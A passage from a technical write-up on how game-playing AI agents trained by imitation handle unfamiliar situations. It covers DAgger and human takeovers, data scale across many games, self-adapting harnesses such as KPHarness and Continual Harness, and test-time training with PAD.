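In practice, Ross and colleagues needed far fewer rounds. They tested DAgger in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track where the kart can fall off into space. The policy was a linear function from a tiny image to a steering angle. Policies that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, and adding more laps barely helped because the laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of getting away from one at close range,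 and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and Mario got further. Both policies were very small by current standards, but it is still common for an agent to get stuck against a wall because its training data has no expert examples from that position.

### Human takeovers in Open-P2P

Step 3 is awkward with human experts, because a few minutes of play produces thousands of screens to label. Experts could instead press keys while watching the agent play, but their keys wouldn't affect the game, and it is hard to steer without feedback.

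Yue and colleagues used a simpler version for Open-P2P. A person watched the policy play, took control when it got stuck or began behaving strangely, steered it back to a sensible position and returned control. The team then trained on the human's actions and masked the agent's. With $m_t=1$ for a human action and $m_t=0$ for one of the agent's, the loss on such a recording is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

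If the agent pushes against a wall for ten seconds and a person then spends three seconds turning it around, 200 of the 260 recorded actions are the mistake. Without the mask, 77% of the recording would train the policy to keep pushing. The agent's frames presumably remain in the input as history, in which case the policy also learns to turn when it has made no progress for ten seconds, which would counteract the tendency to copy past actions.

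These takeovers made up less than 1% of the data, or at most about 83 hours, which is roughly two hours for each of the 40-odd games. It isn't clear how much they helped, since the team doesn't compare policies trained with and without them. DAgger's guarantee doesn't directly apply, because the human supplies no labels for the moments before the takeover, and after it the human's actions determine which states are visited.

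The other 99% came from experienced players with different monitors, mouse sensitivities and styles, who recorded only active play. Software flagged recordings where one key was down for more than 60% of the frames, where the player pressed more than six keys at once, or where little happened. It also flagged recordings to which a small policy model assigned low probability. This last check could reduce coverage, because rare situations are improbable too, but people reviewed the flagged recordings, so unusual ones could still be kept.

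After the games were recorded, a vision-language model added written instructions to the recordings, such as "move toward the skull gate". Such instructions helped in a *Quake* maze where the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without text, Open-P2P often missed some of the buttons. Yue and colleagues expected this, since walking past a button differs only slightly from what the expert did and so adds little to the loss. The instruction "press the red button" substantially raised the success rate for every model size, over five runs each. But Open-P2P follows only simple instructions that resemble those in its training data, so the data's coverage limits the use of text too.

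### Manufacturing the missing situations

Image augmentation is the cheapest way to widen the data. The training program alters each recorded screen with a random transformation $g$ and keeps the action label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid g(o))\big].$$

This assumes that the correct action for $o$ is also correct for $g(o)$. That holds if $g$ slightly darkens a corridor, but if $g$ mirrors the corridor, the program must also swap left and right in the label.

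Open-P2P's alterations were mild:

| Alteration | Probability | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 100% | Up to 3 degrees either way |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 25% | Shifts of up to 0.2 |
| Color of the lighting | 25% | One of four presets |
| Sideways shift | 25% | Up to 3% of the width, about 6 pixels |
| Blur | 20% | Gaussian or motion blur |
| Sharpening | 15% | Factor of 0.5 to 1.5 |
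| Camera noise | 10% | Varying intensity |

If the program draws these independently, about 26% of the images get only the rotation. Besides narrowing the gap between recorded and live video, these alterations should help with small visual shifts, such as a patch that changes the color grading. But slightly darkening a surface scene doesn't turn it into a cave, and changing the colors can't add actions the recorded player didn't take, such as lighting a torch.

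A developer can generate whole tasks to get new actions as well as new pictures. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a policy that learned by behavior cloning from 150.3 hours of synthetic demonstrations (26.9 in *Minecraft* and 123.4 in *Roblox*), without DAgger or reinforcement learning. One task is to cross a bridge with moving lasers and gaps. The gaps vary between 2.4 and 3.0 units, well within the running jump's range of 5. The player starts facing up to 20 degrees away from the bridge's direction, so the demonstrations include turning back toward it, which a skilled player's ordinary recordings might rarely contain.

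The same could work for caves if the developer can build them. But the developer has to think of a situation before generating it, and a tired human player on a ten-hour run will get into many that nobody thought of.

### Thousands of hours, many games

The alternative is to record a large amount of varied play. The best example is Lumine 2, the agent that Zou describes, which learned from more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It takes the screen as input and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It finished the main storyline of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and that of *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. It also finished the main storyline of *Phantom Liberty*, a *Cyberpunk* expansion that was not in its training data.

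*Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model by Alibaba, and trained it on 256 H100 graphics processors. The agent reads the screen and acts five times a second, so the *Cyberpunk* run took about 427,000 decisions. An agent can't get through that many without mistakes, so Lumine 2 must recover from most of the ones it makes. The games probably make recovery easier. They save progress automatically, and a death usually sets the agent back a few minutes, which keeps $u$ small.

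Its predecessor, the agent in *Lumine*, was trained on much narrower data. It learned from 1,731 hours of play in *Genshin Impact*, then from 200 hours of play paired with instructions and 15 hours paired with written reasoning. It completed a five-hour storyline in that game. With no further training, it also completed 100-minute missions in *Wuthering Waves* and the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*.

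*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) has by far the most data of these agents. The team collected 71,000 hours of online videos in which players showed their controller live in a corner of the screen. A network read the buttons and joysticks from that picture, with 96% accuracy per frame for the buttons. The team kept only stretches where the player was doing something at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also masked the controller during training so that the policy couldn't read the player's inputs from the screen, as it could from the brake light in the driving example.

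| Agent | Hours of play | Games | History in its input | Length of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumine | About 1,950 | *Genshin Impact* | Up to 20 recent steps | Up to five hours |
| Open-P2P | 8,300 | More than 40 | 10 seconds | One to two minutes |
| Lumine 2 | More than 10,000 | 134 | 24 seconds, plus several minutes in less detail | Up to 23.7 hours |
| NitroGen | 40,000 | More than 1,000 | One frame | A few minutes |

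The amount of training data alone doesn't explain these results. NitroGen had about four times as much data as Lumine 2 but attempted only short tasks, with the game paused while the model computed each batch of actions. The agents also differ in size, memory, label quality and the models they started from, so the table can't show which of these differences affected the results. The tests differ too, and no one has run all four agents on the same game.

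The hours in NitroGen's data are also spread unevenly across games. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each, so together they account for over 37% of the total. Only 91 games have more than 100 hours, and well over a hundred have an hour or less.

The variety of games seems to matter. Kaneko (2026), in *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*, reports that an AI trained on 1,600 hours of *Minecraft* did not become good at other games, even though *Minecraft* offers a very wide range of activities.

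#### Where Lumine 2 still fails

According to Zou, low-level control (aiming, steering and pressing the right button in time) is no longer the agent's main limitation. The recurring failures involve memory and in-context learning, the ability to adapt to information in the input without changing the weights. The agent's design makes this plausible. If its longer memory covers five minutes, it holds about 0.35% of the *Cyberpunk* run, and anything the agent learned earlier is lost unless the game displays it again, for instance in a quest log.

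*『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も* (Kaneko, 2026) also reports that the agent's performance depends on the game and that it can be quite clumsy. Faisal notes that the published material gives completion times but no success rates per game or count of retries. Completing a game once is a remarkable result, but it gives little indication of how reliably the agent can do so. An agent that finishes a game in only 30% of its attempts still has an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five attempts.

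### What a relative gain hides

NitroGen's headline result is a relative improvement of up to 52% on unseen games. To measure this, Magne and colleagues removed one game from the training data, trained NitroGen on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on the removed game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on that game with the same data and computing budget. They did this for two games, a roguelike seen from above at an angle and a 3D action role-playing game.

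The 52% comes from an experiment that used 30 hours of recordings from the new game, so the game was no longer unseen by the time of the test. The result shows that experience of other games makes those 30 hours more useful, which helps a developer who can collect that much data. It doesn't show how a frozen policy performs in a game it wasn't trained on.

The figure is also the best of several task types. When the team varied the amount of data instead, the average gain was 10%. And a relative gain means very different things depending on the starting point:

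| Success from scratch | After a 52% relative gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.6% | 3% |
| 25% | 38% | 17% |
| 50% | 76% | 52% |

Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the network that started from scratch succeeded at most 66% of the time on those tasks. The absolute rate is what matters in a long game. An agent that must pass ten such tasks in a row, with no retries, succeeds 6.4% of the time if its success rate on each task is 76%, and about 0.006% of the time if that rate is 38%.

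NitroGen's results without fine-tuning are more direct evidence about unfamiliar situations. It did about as well in games that generate new levels for every run as in games with fixed levels that it may have partly memorized. This is encouraging, but each game's average comes from only 15 runs, so its standard error can reach 13 percentage points. The new levels also still use the usual enemies and platforms.

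### A new title can be familiar

The argument for scale is that with enough games in the training data, hardly anything in the next game will be new. Lumine 2 is good evidence for this. It was tested on 35 games, 14 of which were not in its training data, and Faisal reports that it made hours of progress in every one.

But an unseen title may still resemble games in the training data. *Phantom Liberty* has a new district, new characters and new missions, but the player walks, drives, shoots and reads the map much as in the base game, which the agent had trained on. Its horror mission, where the usual response to an enemy is wrong, is on only one branch of the story, so an agent can finish the expansion without playing it. *Wuthering Waves* is similar enough to *Genshin Impact* that players often compare the two. *Honkai: Star Rail* is a better test for an agent trained on *Genshin Impact*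 because its combat is turn-based, though it comes from the same company and has similar menus and quests.

The results are still useful, because most new chapters and games reuse old mechanics, and an agent that handles all of those has solved a large part of the practical problem. But because of that reuse, a count of unseen titles overstates how far the agent has gone beyond its data. A better measure would be the policy's loss on human play in the new title, taken separately for each region and activity, as in the diagnosis of the caves. If the loss is as low as in the training games, playing the title requires nothing substantially new.

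### More hours when caves stay at 1%

Scale can also mean more hours of the same mix. Yue and colleagues found that the test loss of their largest model followed

$$L(D)=1.111+\left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336},$$

where $D$ is the number of training frames and the loss is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, with 1 being perfect. More data can't reduce the first term. Each doubling of the data shrinks the second by about 15%, so halving it takes about 19 times as much. The team used roughly 7,000 hours for this experiment, and 19 times that is over 130,000.

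The cave example had 100 hours of recordings, one of them underground, with a loss of 0.5 on the surface and 3.0 in the caves. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the gap of 2.5 shrinks with the hours of cave play at the same rate as Open-P2P's second term, and that the surface loss stays put:

| Recordings | Hours in caves | Loss in caves | Average loss on the recorded mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 | 3.0 | 0.525 |
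| 1,000 hours, caves still 1% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.515 |
| 10,000 hours, caves still 1% | 100 | 1.4 | 0.509 |
| 100 hours plus 9 in caves | 10 | 2.0 | 0.515 |

The last row's average uses the original mix, with 1% caves, so that it can be compared with the others. More hours of ordinary recording help in caves, even though the share of cave data stays the same. A loss of 3.0 means the policy typically gives the right action a probability of 5%, and a loss of 1.4 means about 25%. But nine hours of play recorded in caves help as much there as 900 hours of ordinary recording. Takeovers have a similar advantage because they happen where the agent fails.

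A developer who has no one to record more play could count each cave frame ten times in the loss. This gives caves more weight in training, but the data is still the same hour of play, and a large network may end up memorizing it.

The calculation understates the benefit of scale because it assumes that surface play teaches the policy nothing about caves, when walking and fighting carry over. Adding other games may help even more, since some of them will have dark tunnels and torches. Such overlap probably accounts for much of what Lumine 2 gained from its 134 games. But if the caves require something that appears nowhere in the data, the hours of relevant play stay at zero however much the total grows.

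Changed rules are an even bigger problem, because the right action can change while the screen stays the same. After the patch that shortens the character's jump, a good player at a wide gap looks for a bridge instead of jumping. Suppose the developer has 10,000 hours of play from before the patch and 10 from after it, and the gap comes up equally often per hour in both. The policy with the lowest loss then jumps 99.9% of the time (10,000/10,010) and falls. Adding another 10,000 hours from before the patch would raise this to 99.95%.

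The developer could discard the old recordings of that gap, but would need to know what the patch changed. If the recordings stay, a frozen policy can handle the gap correctly only if its input reveals the new rule, perhaps through a version number or a record of a jump that fell short a minute ago. The training data must also include players who changed their plans after such a surprise.

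## Adapting what surrounds a frozen policy

Given the same input, a frozen policy always outputs the same action probabilities. Whatever the agent learns during play must therefore change the policy's input, or change what happens to its output. Both are the job of the harness, the software around a policy that supplies its context and memory and may check or replace its actions. Let $h_t$ be the play so far, $g$ the task in words and $M$ what the harness has stored. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *KPHarness*, write one decision as three steps:

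$$c_t=\mathcal{C}(h_t,g,M),\qquad \tilde a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t),\qquad a_t=\mathcal{I}(h_t,g,M,\tilde a_t).$$

The harness assembles a context $c_t$, the policy outputs an action $\tilde a_t$, and the harness passes that action to the game, blocks it or replaces it. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but $\mathcal{C}$, $\mathcal{I}$ and $M$ can all change during play. For instance, clearing the visual history of a lost navigation agent changes $\mathcal{C}$.

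### What a little recent play can reveal

In many 3D games, a sensitivity setting determines how far the view turns when the player moves the mouse. A model can infer that setting from a few seconds of frames and mouse movements, but not from a single frame. *D2E* (Choi, Jung et al., 2025) measured how much such a record helps in *Battlefield 6*, a shooter that was absent from its model's training data. Without the record, the scale of the predicted mouse movements was off by a factor of 3.1 horizontally and 3.6 vertically. When the input began with 2,048 tokens (the units in which the model reads frames and key presses) of play from the game, the factors fell to 1.07 and 1.05. Fine-tuning the weights on the game gave nearly the same result, 1.06 and 1.04.

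The extra context improved little else. Keyboard accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, compared with 59% after fine-tuning, and there was almost no difference in the 2D game *Ogu and the Secret Forest*. Sensitivity is a single number that presumably varied across the training recordings, so the model had already learned to infer it.

This model is an inverse dynamics model, not a policy. It infers the player's inputs from video, using frames up to 100 milliseconds ahead. When Choi and colleagues trained it without those future frames, the correlation between predicted and actual mouse movements dropped from about 0.8 to 0.1 or less. A policy never sees future frames, so it might benefit less from the same context. However, it could run its own test by moving the mouse and observing how far the view turns.

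The *Minecraft* policy in *KPHarness* gives a rough idea of how much recent context helps an agent during play. The policy is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that learned from about 765,000 recorded trajectories and then by reinforcement learning on 32 tasks, so it isn't a pure imitation policy. Chen and colleagues tested it on 149 mining, combat and crafting tasks. When it always chose its most probable output, it completed 23 tasks if it saw only the current frame and 26 if it also saw the previous ten turns, or two seconds of play.

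Sampling with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.7) and no history helped more, and the same policy completed 39 tasks. As in the cave example, sampling keeps the agent from pushing against one wall indefinitely. These results come from one run of each setup, but they suggest trying different sampling temperatures before building anything more elaborate.

### Finding out why the agent is stuck

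Suppose the agent is trying to dig up sand and gets nowhere. The block may have slipped out of view or be too far away, something may be in between, or the agent may stop hitting it too early. The failed runs can look much alike, yet each cause calls for a different correction. KPHarness therefore tests the possible causes during play:

1. The harness detects that progress has stalled or that an action keeps failing.
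2. It chooses a probe, a short test such as looking down, stepping forward or continuing to attack.
3. The new frames and the game's feedback narrow down the cause.
4. The harness picks a stored recovery rule for that cause, adapts it to the task and tries it.
5. It records how much the probe and the rule helped.

To choose among probes, the harness adds an estimate of each one's usefulness to a bonus for probes it has rarely tried in this kind of situation. With the settings in the experiments, the score of probe $v$ is

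$$\frac{Q_v+0.25\,\bar q_v}{N_v+0.25}+1.2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+N)}{N_v+1}},$$

where $N_v$ is how often the harness has tried $v$ in this situation, $Q_v$ is the total usefulness of those tries, $\bar q_v$ is the probe's average usefulness across all situations, and $N$ counts the tries of all probes here. Suppose the harness has stepped back four times during mining stalls, with a total usefulness of 1.2 and an average of 0.3 everywhere. That scores 0.30 + 0.68 = 0.98. Looking down has an average of 0.2 elsewhere, but the harness has never tried it in a mining stall, so it scores 0.20 + 1.52 = 1.72 and goes next. Recovery rules compete in the same way.

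A probe's usefulness is measured mostly by the progress that follows it, with smaller additions for reward and unfamiliar screens, and deductions for resources used and failure. If the run succeeds, earlier choices also get a bonus, which shrinks by a fifth for each step back from the end. A probe that contributed nothing can therefore get the bonus just because it came before a success.

In one run, the agent had to gather sand in a desert. At decision 23 it had stalled, and the harness selected a rule to back up and turn. One decision later, the harness detected that the agent had lost its target and was facing the wrong way, so it selected a rule for finding and centering the target. The harness turned these general rules into an instruction to look down, center a sand block and keep attacking it. The agent finished the task at decision 29. A version of the harness that doesn't learn from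 its probes used all 100 decisions and failed.

### The paired test

Lasting changes to the harness go through a slower process. After a failed run, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the records of the probes and up to four frames, then proposes an edit to the harness's instructions and settings. The old and new harnesses then play the same task with the same random seed and stored memory. A run scores 1 for success, plus 0.005 for each point of game reward, minus 0.2 if failures cascade. The edit stays only if the new harness scores at least 0.01 higher than the old one. Each task gets up to three rounds of this process.

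This is a weak test because it compares one run with one run. An edit can pass by earning two extra points of reward, even if both runs fail, or by luck. Suppose an edit changes nothing, and every run succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others. The new harness then succeeds where the old one fails in 16% of tests, and at least one of three useless edits passes 41% of the time. Sharing a seed may reduce these rates. In the experiment, edits passed for 14 of the 110 tasks that the bare policy had failed, but only five of the 14 also beat the original harness on a new seed.

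That second comparison helps determine which recovery rules are available for later tasks, since a rule is added to the shared collection only if it wins on the new seed or works again on another task. The comparison doesn't reverse an edit that has already been accepted.

Chen and colleagues compared the full system with the bare policy, with a fixed harness of hand-written recovery rules, and with a knowledge-only version that searches for rules in the same way but doesn't learn which probes to use:

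| Setup | Mining (50 tasks) | Combat (49) | Crafting (50) | Total (149) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare policy | 20 | 18 | 1 | 39 |
| Fixed harness | 23 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Knowledge only | 25 | 30 | 8 | 63 |
| Full KPHarness | 29 | 33 | 8 | 70 |

The last two rows probably overstate the benefit, because those systems had practiced on the 110 tasks that the bare policy failed. The policy also samples its actions, so a second attempt without any harness would likely have solved some of them too.

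Sixty unseen tasks are a fairer test because the researchers allowed no further learning on them. The bare policy completed 8, the knowledge-only version 7 and the full system 15. The full system's lead over the bare policy is encouraging, but it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent.

Adding a fixed collection of recovery rules to probing did not help. Of the 110 failed tasks, the harness solved 13 with probing and the rules, and 15 with probing alone. Most of the rules were about finding a target again or getting away from a wall, so they were no use to an agent stuck in a crafting menu.

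These tasks are also very short compared with a commercial game. A run lasts at most 100 decisions, or 20 seconds of game time. The search for improvements took 1,861 runs and at least 547 GPU-hours, far less than the at least 12,155 GPU-hours used for the policy's reinforcement learning.

#### What requires a sandbox

Detecting a stall, probing, trying a rule and updating the scores can all happen in ordinary play. The paired test needs a sandbox, a copy of the game that the software can reset at will, because the old and new harness must start from the same position. The comparison on a new seed also needs a sandbox. In a single-player game with savestates, a developer could pause the main run and test an edit on a copy. Online games against other people rarely allow this.

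Probes also have lasting effects outside a sandbox. Swinging a sword to check whether a target is in range is harmless to a block of sand, but in many games it would turn a friendly shopkeeper hostile. KPHarness deducts a fixed 0.05 for each action probe, regardless of how much damage it might do.

### Learning within a single run

*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a system that edits its own harness during play, without resets. Its policy is a general-purpose model with frozen weights, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, that reads the game state and picks actions. This model isn't an imitation policy, and it is much better at writing code and plans than the *Minecraft* policy above.

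The harness has four editable parts. A prompt holds the current strategy, and a memory stores facts and possible rules. Skills are short Python programs that can analyze the screen or send actions to the game, and subagents are separate model calls that handle specialized tasks. At regular intervals, another model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of play and rewrites all four parts.

In *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald*, the system started with no memories, tools or game-specific help. It reached the early and middle milestones in a number of button presses comparable to that of a harness people had built by hand for the games. The Pokémon work also includes a loop that updates the weights of an open model, so the policy is no longer frozen at that stage.

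*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested a similar method in 24-hour runs. The agent's self-developed harnesses matched or beat the expert-built one for about the first 80% of the benchmark. Starting a new run with a harness from an earlier run sped up the early game by as much as 20%. But when the inherited harness was frozen as well, the agent did worse as the game became harder. Frozen notes also leave gaps, since tactics that work in the first few towns provide little information about the later ones.

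Hidden rules are a harder test of adaptation. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that don't explain their rules, controls or scoring. On its 25 public games, Continual Harness scored 20.5% and cost $774. Hermes, another harness with memory and skills, scored 8.3% with the same model and cost $5,674. Programs that Continual Harness had saved as skills produced 62% of its actions. Hermes also wrote a lot of code but kept almost none of it, and only 0.07% of its tool calls saved a skill or a memory.

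Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness, 70 to 64, so the difference in score comes from efficiency. On completed levels, Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline, and Hermes used 15.3 times as many. The stopping rules exaggerate that gap. A Continual Harness game ended once a level took more than five times the human number of actions, so its average excludes very slow completions, whereas Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. Each game also ran only once.

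#### Notes that become wrong

Without a paired test, a mistaken conclusion can stay in the harness and influence everything that follows. Karten lists misleading evidence and dependence on strong models as weaknesses of the system. For ARC-AGI-3, each memory has a confidence level from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a repeatedly confirmed rule). This should slow the spread of bad guesses, but it doesn't help when a patch makes a previously correct rule wrong. After a hundred successful jumps, a note that the agent can clear a certain gap would have the highest confidence, and it would be wrong as soon as a patch shortened the jump.

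*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this case for language-model agents. After each task, its method, ReHarness, revises the notes the agent consulted, based on how the attempt went. It needs no replays of old tasks or separate validation data. On three benchmarks, it did better than other methods based on memory and reflection, and it corrected outdated or overly general notes when the tasks changed. In the jumping example, the first fall would lead it to revise the note about the gap.

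An edit that solves one problem can break something that used to work, even though the model hasn't changed. For example, telling an agent to attack whatever blocks its path may get it out of the caves but make it attack villagers the next time it visits a village. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) therefore accepts an edit only if it helps with the current problem, preserves earlier successes and is valid. Checking earlier successes means repeating them under the same conditions, which in a game again requires savestates.

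### When a recipe changes

A rule change can invalidate an agent's plan while leaving all its movement skills intact. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Craftax, a simplified survival game where the agent gathers wood, builds a table and tools, and eventually mines a diamond. A language model reads the game's manual and describes what each skill requires and produces. Reinforcement learning trains a small policy for each skill, and a planner orders the skills. The policies receive a list of nearby blocks and the inventory instead of pixels, and they don't learn from human recordings.

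The researchers changed one recipe at a time and measured how often the agent still obtained a diamond. They compared SCALAR, with and without corrected skill descriptions, to a single policy that had learned with PPO:

| Changed recipe | PPO | SCALAR, old descriptions | SCALAR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron instead of 1 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
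| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Crafting table needs 3 wood instead of 2 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |
| Iron sword needs 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

The old description of the pickaxe lists one piece of iron, so the planner has the agent collect one piece and try to craft the pickaxe, which fails. In a few runs, the agent happens to have picked up a second piece, and the crafting succeeds. The language model compares these successful runs with its description, finds the extra iron and corrects the amount required.

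The crafting table shows the risk of relying on a plan. Nearly every later step depends on the table, so one wrong number in the plan cut SCALAR's success to 0.7%, while PPO, which follows no explicit plan, did almost as well as before. The sword isn't needed for the diamond, and SCALAR never makes one. PPO had learned to pursue every achievement in the game, including the sword, and lost most of its success.

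Zabounidis and colleagues credit the corrected descriptions for the recovery. However, SCALAR's normal training restarts a partly trained skill whenever its description changes, so some retraining may have contributed, and the result may not hold for frozen weights. The method also needs successes to learn from, normally ten, which at the rates above would take about 185 runs with the changed pickaxe and about 1,400 with the changed table. That is practical in a fast simulator, where a billion frames take about an hour, but not during a ten-hour game. Commercial games often display the new recipe on the crafting screen, and a harness that reads the screen could correct the number after one failure.

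### What a harness cannot supply

In the three-step formula, every action that reaches the game comes either from the policy acting under some context or from the harness. If no context leads the policy to the right behavior and the harness has no program for it, editing the harness won't help. Crafting in *Minecraft* comes close to this case. It requires precise mouse work in menus, and the full KPHarness completed only 8 of the 50 crafting tasks it had practiced on and 1 of 20 new ones.

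What the harness can supply depends on the game. In the invented caves, a policy that had reverted to average actions would almost never attack enough times in a row to break a rock. A rule that holds down the attack key for a second whenever rock blocks the way would solve that. A fight in the dark is much harder to script because the agent must aim and dodge several times a second based on what it sees. A program that could do this would amount to a second policy. Large models are usually too slow to take over directly, which is why KPHarness keeps its Gemini calls outside the fast control loop. Speed matters less in *Pokémon*, where the game mostly waits for the next button press.

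By this reasoning, an agent like Lumine 2, with good control but a memory of only minutes, should benefit more from a harness than an agent that can't fight. A developer can check which kind of agent they have by loading a savestate just before the obstacle and letting the policy try repeatedly, with sampling on and several different instructions. If the policy gets past even occasionally, a harness may raise its success rate. If it fails 300 independent attempts in a row, its success rate under those instructions is probably below 1%.

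## Updating the weights without a reward

A harness can't do much when a cave is so dark that the model barely detects its features, because the weights that compute those features have to change. During play there is no expert to provide the right action, and often no reward either. But the agent always has access to the action it just sent and the screens before and after it. Test-time training can use this information. It updates some of a model's weights on the data the model receives during use, usually without labels or reward.

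### Predicting the agent's own action

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, applied this idea to policies that act from images. Their method, PAD, divides the network into three parts. An encoder $E$ with weights $\theta_e$ turns a screen into features, and an action head with weights $\theta_a$ turns the features into action probabilities. An auxiliary head $I$ with weights $\theta_s$ receives the features of two consecutive screens and predicts which action came between them. Its loss is

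$$L(\theta_e,\theta_s)=\ell\big(a_t,\;I(E(o_t),E(o_{t+1}))\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the squared error for continuous actions and the log loss for a choice among keys.

Before deployment, all three parts train together by minimizing $J(\theta_e,\theta_a)+\alpha L(\theta_e,\theta_s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the auxiliary task. In Hansen's experiments, $J$ was a reinforcement learning objective. For an imitation policy it would be the usual log loss, and the recordings already contain everything $L$ needs. During play, $J$ drops out and each step goes as follows:

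1. The policy chooses $a_t$, and the program sends it to the game.
2. The next screen arrives, and the auxiliary head predicts $a_t$ from the two screens.
3. One gradient step on $L$ changes $\theta_e$ and $\theta_s$.
4. The action head, whose weights stay fixed, chooses the next action from the updated encoder's features.

Predicting the features of the next screen instead can fail if the encoder and the predictor can both change, because they can reach a perfect score by giving every screen the same features. Identical features would make it impossible to tell which action the agent took.

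#### One update in the cave

Suppose the agent faces a wall with a passage on its left, as in the earlier example of a fading signal. Darkness has reduced the signal from the screen to 20% of its usual strength. An agent that always takes the most probable action walks forward, because "left" scores higher than "forward" only when the signal is above about 23% of its usual strength.

Let the encoder have a single weight $w$ that multiplies the signal, with $w=1$ after training. On the surface, a 10-degree turn changes the feature by 10, and the auxiliary head reads the angle directly from that change. The agent has just turned 10 degrees on its way into the cave, but in the dark the feature changed by only $2w$. The loss is therefore

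$$L=(10-2w)^2=64,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=-4(10-2w)=-32.$$

With a step size of 0.01, $w$ rises to 1.32 and the signal to 26% of its usual strength, which is just enough for the agent to turn left. If the next 19 transitions were also turns of 10 degrees, the signal would reach 85% after one second of play. The action head hasn't changed, but its input is now more like the input it received from surface scenes during training.

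The turn was essential to the update. In this simple model, an agent that is already stuck pushing against the wall learns nothing, because the angle and the change in the feature are both zero, and so is the update.

### Results, including a *Doom* maze

Hansen and colleagues first tested PAD on simulated bodies that had to walk, balance or catch a ball. When they randomly changed the colors, updating the encoder improved the average score on all nine tasks, though some gains were tiny. Updating raised the walking score from 406 to 468, and from 3,830 to 5,505 in runs ten times as long, so it kept helping beyond the length of a normal run. On a real robot arm, it raised the success rate for pushing a cube from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth and from 72% to 84% under disco lights, with 25 attempts each.

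The test closest to a commercial game used CRLMaze, a 3D maze built on *Doom* in which the agent collects green columns and avoids lanterns. The agents trained in one maze and then met new textures or lighting. Hansen and colleagues compared predicting the action with another auxiliary task, in which the program rotates the screen by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the rotation. The average scores were:

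| Maze | Action prediction, frozen | Action prediction, updating | Rotation, frozen | Rotation, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 585 | −416 | 729 | 681 |
| New walls | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| New floor | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| New ceiling | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| New lighting | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

An agent that acts at random scores about −870. Rotation prediction gives a convincing gain under new lighting, but its gains for new walls and floors are small compared with the variation between training runs. Action prediction updates ruined the policy everywhere, even in the maze it had trained in. Hansen and colleagues write that performance in the training environment is virtually unchanged. This is true of their other tests but clearly not of this one.

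They suggest that the auxiliary task must depend on features the main task also needs. Predicting actions seems to suit motor control, while predicting rotations suits navigating a scene. They had no automatic way to choose between the tasks, so a developer should first run the updates in the unchanged game, where any drop in performance is easy to see.

### Why the loss can fall while play gets worse

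Let $J$ now be the policy's loss on the actions a good player would take in the new region. Nobody can compute it during play, but it shows what an update does. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the auxiliary loss changes the two losses by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\,\|\nabla L\|^2,\qquad \Delta J\approx-\eta\,\nabla J\cdot\nabla L.$$

The update lowers $L$, but it lowers $J$ only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. For example, with $\nabla L=(2,1)$, $\nabla J=(-1,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$, $L$ falls by 0.5 while $J$ rises by 0.1. Joint training before deployment makes the gradients more likely to agree on familiar screens, but doesn't guarantee that they will agree on new ones.

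This could happen to a stuck agent in a game with discrete keys. Every transition consists of two nearly identical screens with "forward" between them. The network can lower its loss by learning that a motionless picture means "forward", and the encoder's features change in the process. This might also partly explain the failure in the maze, but that is a guess.

The label in $L$ is the action the agent took, whether or not it was a good one, so walking into a wall is as valid an example as walking out of the cave. The updates can therefore restore a skill that the action head already has, by making an unfamiliar screen produce familiar features. They can't teach the agent to light a torch if no recording connected torches with darkness.

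The benefit of updating is less clear when the rules change. Hansen and colleagues also altered the simulated cube's mass, size and friction, and the arm's position and speed. With all of these changed together, updating raised success at pushing from 48% to 76% over 50 configurations. However, the robot still had to push the cube to a target, so its old skill remained useful. Minimizing $L$ would not teach a game agent to look for a bridge after the patch that shortens its jump.

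### When the camera moves

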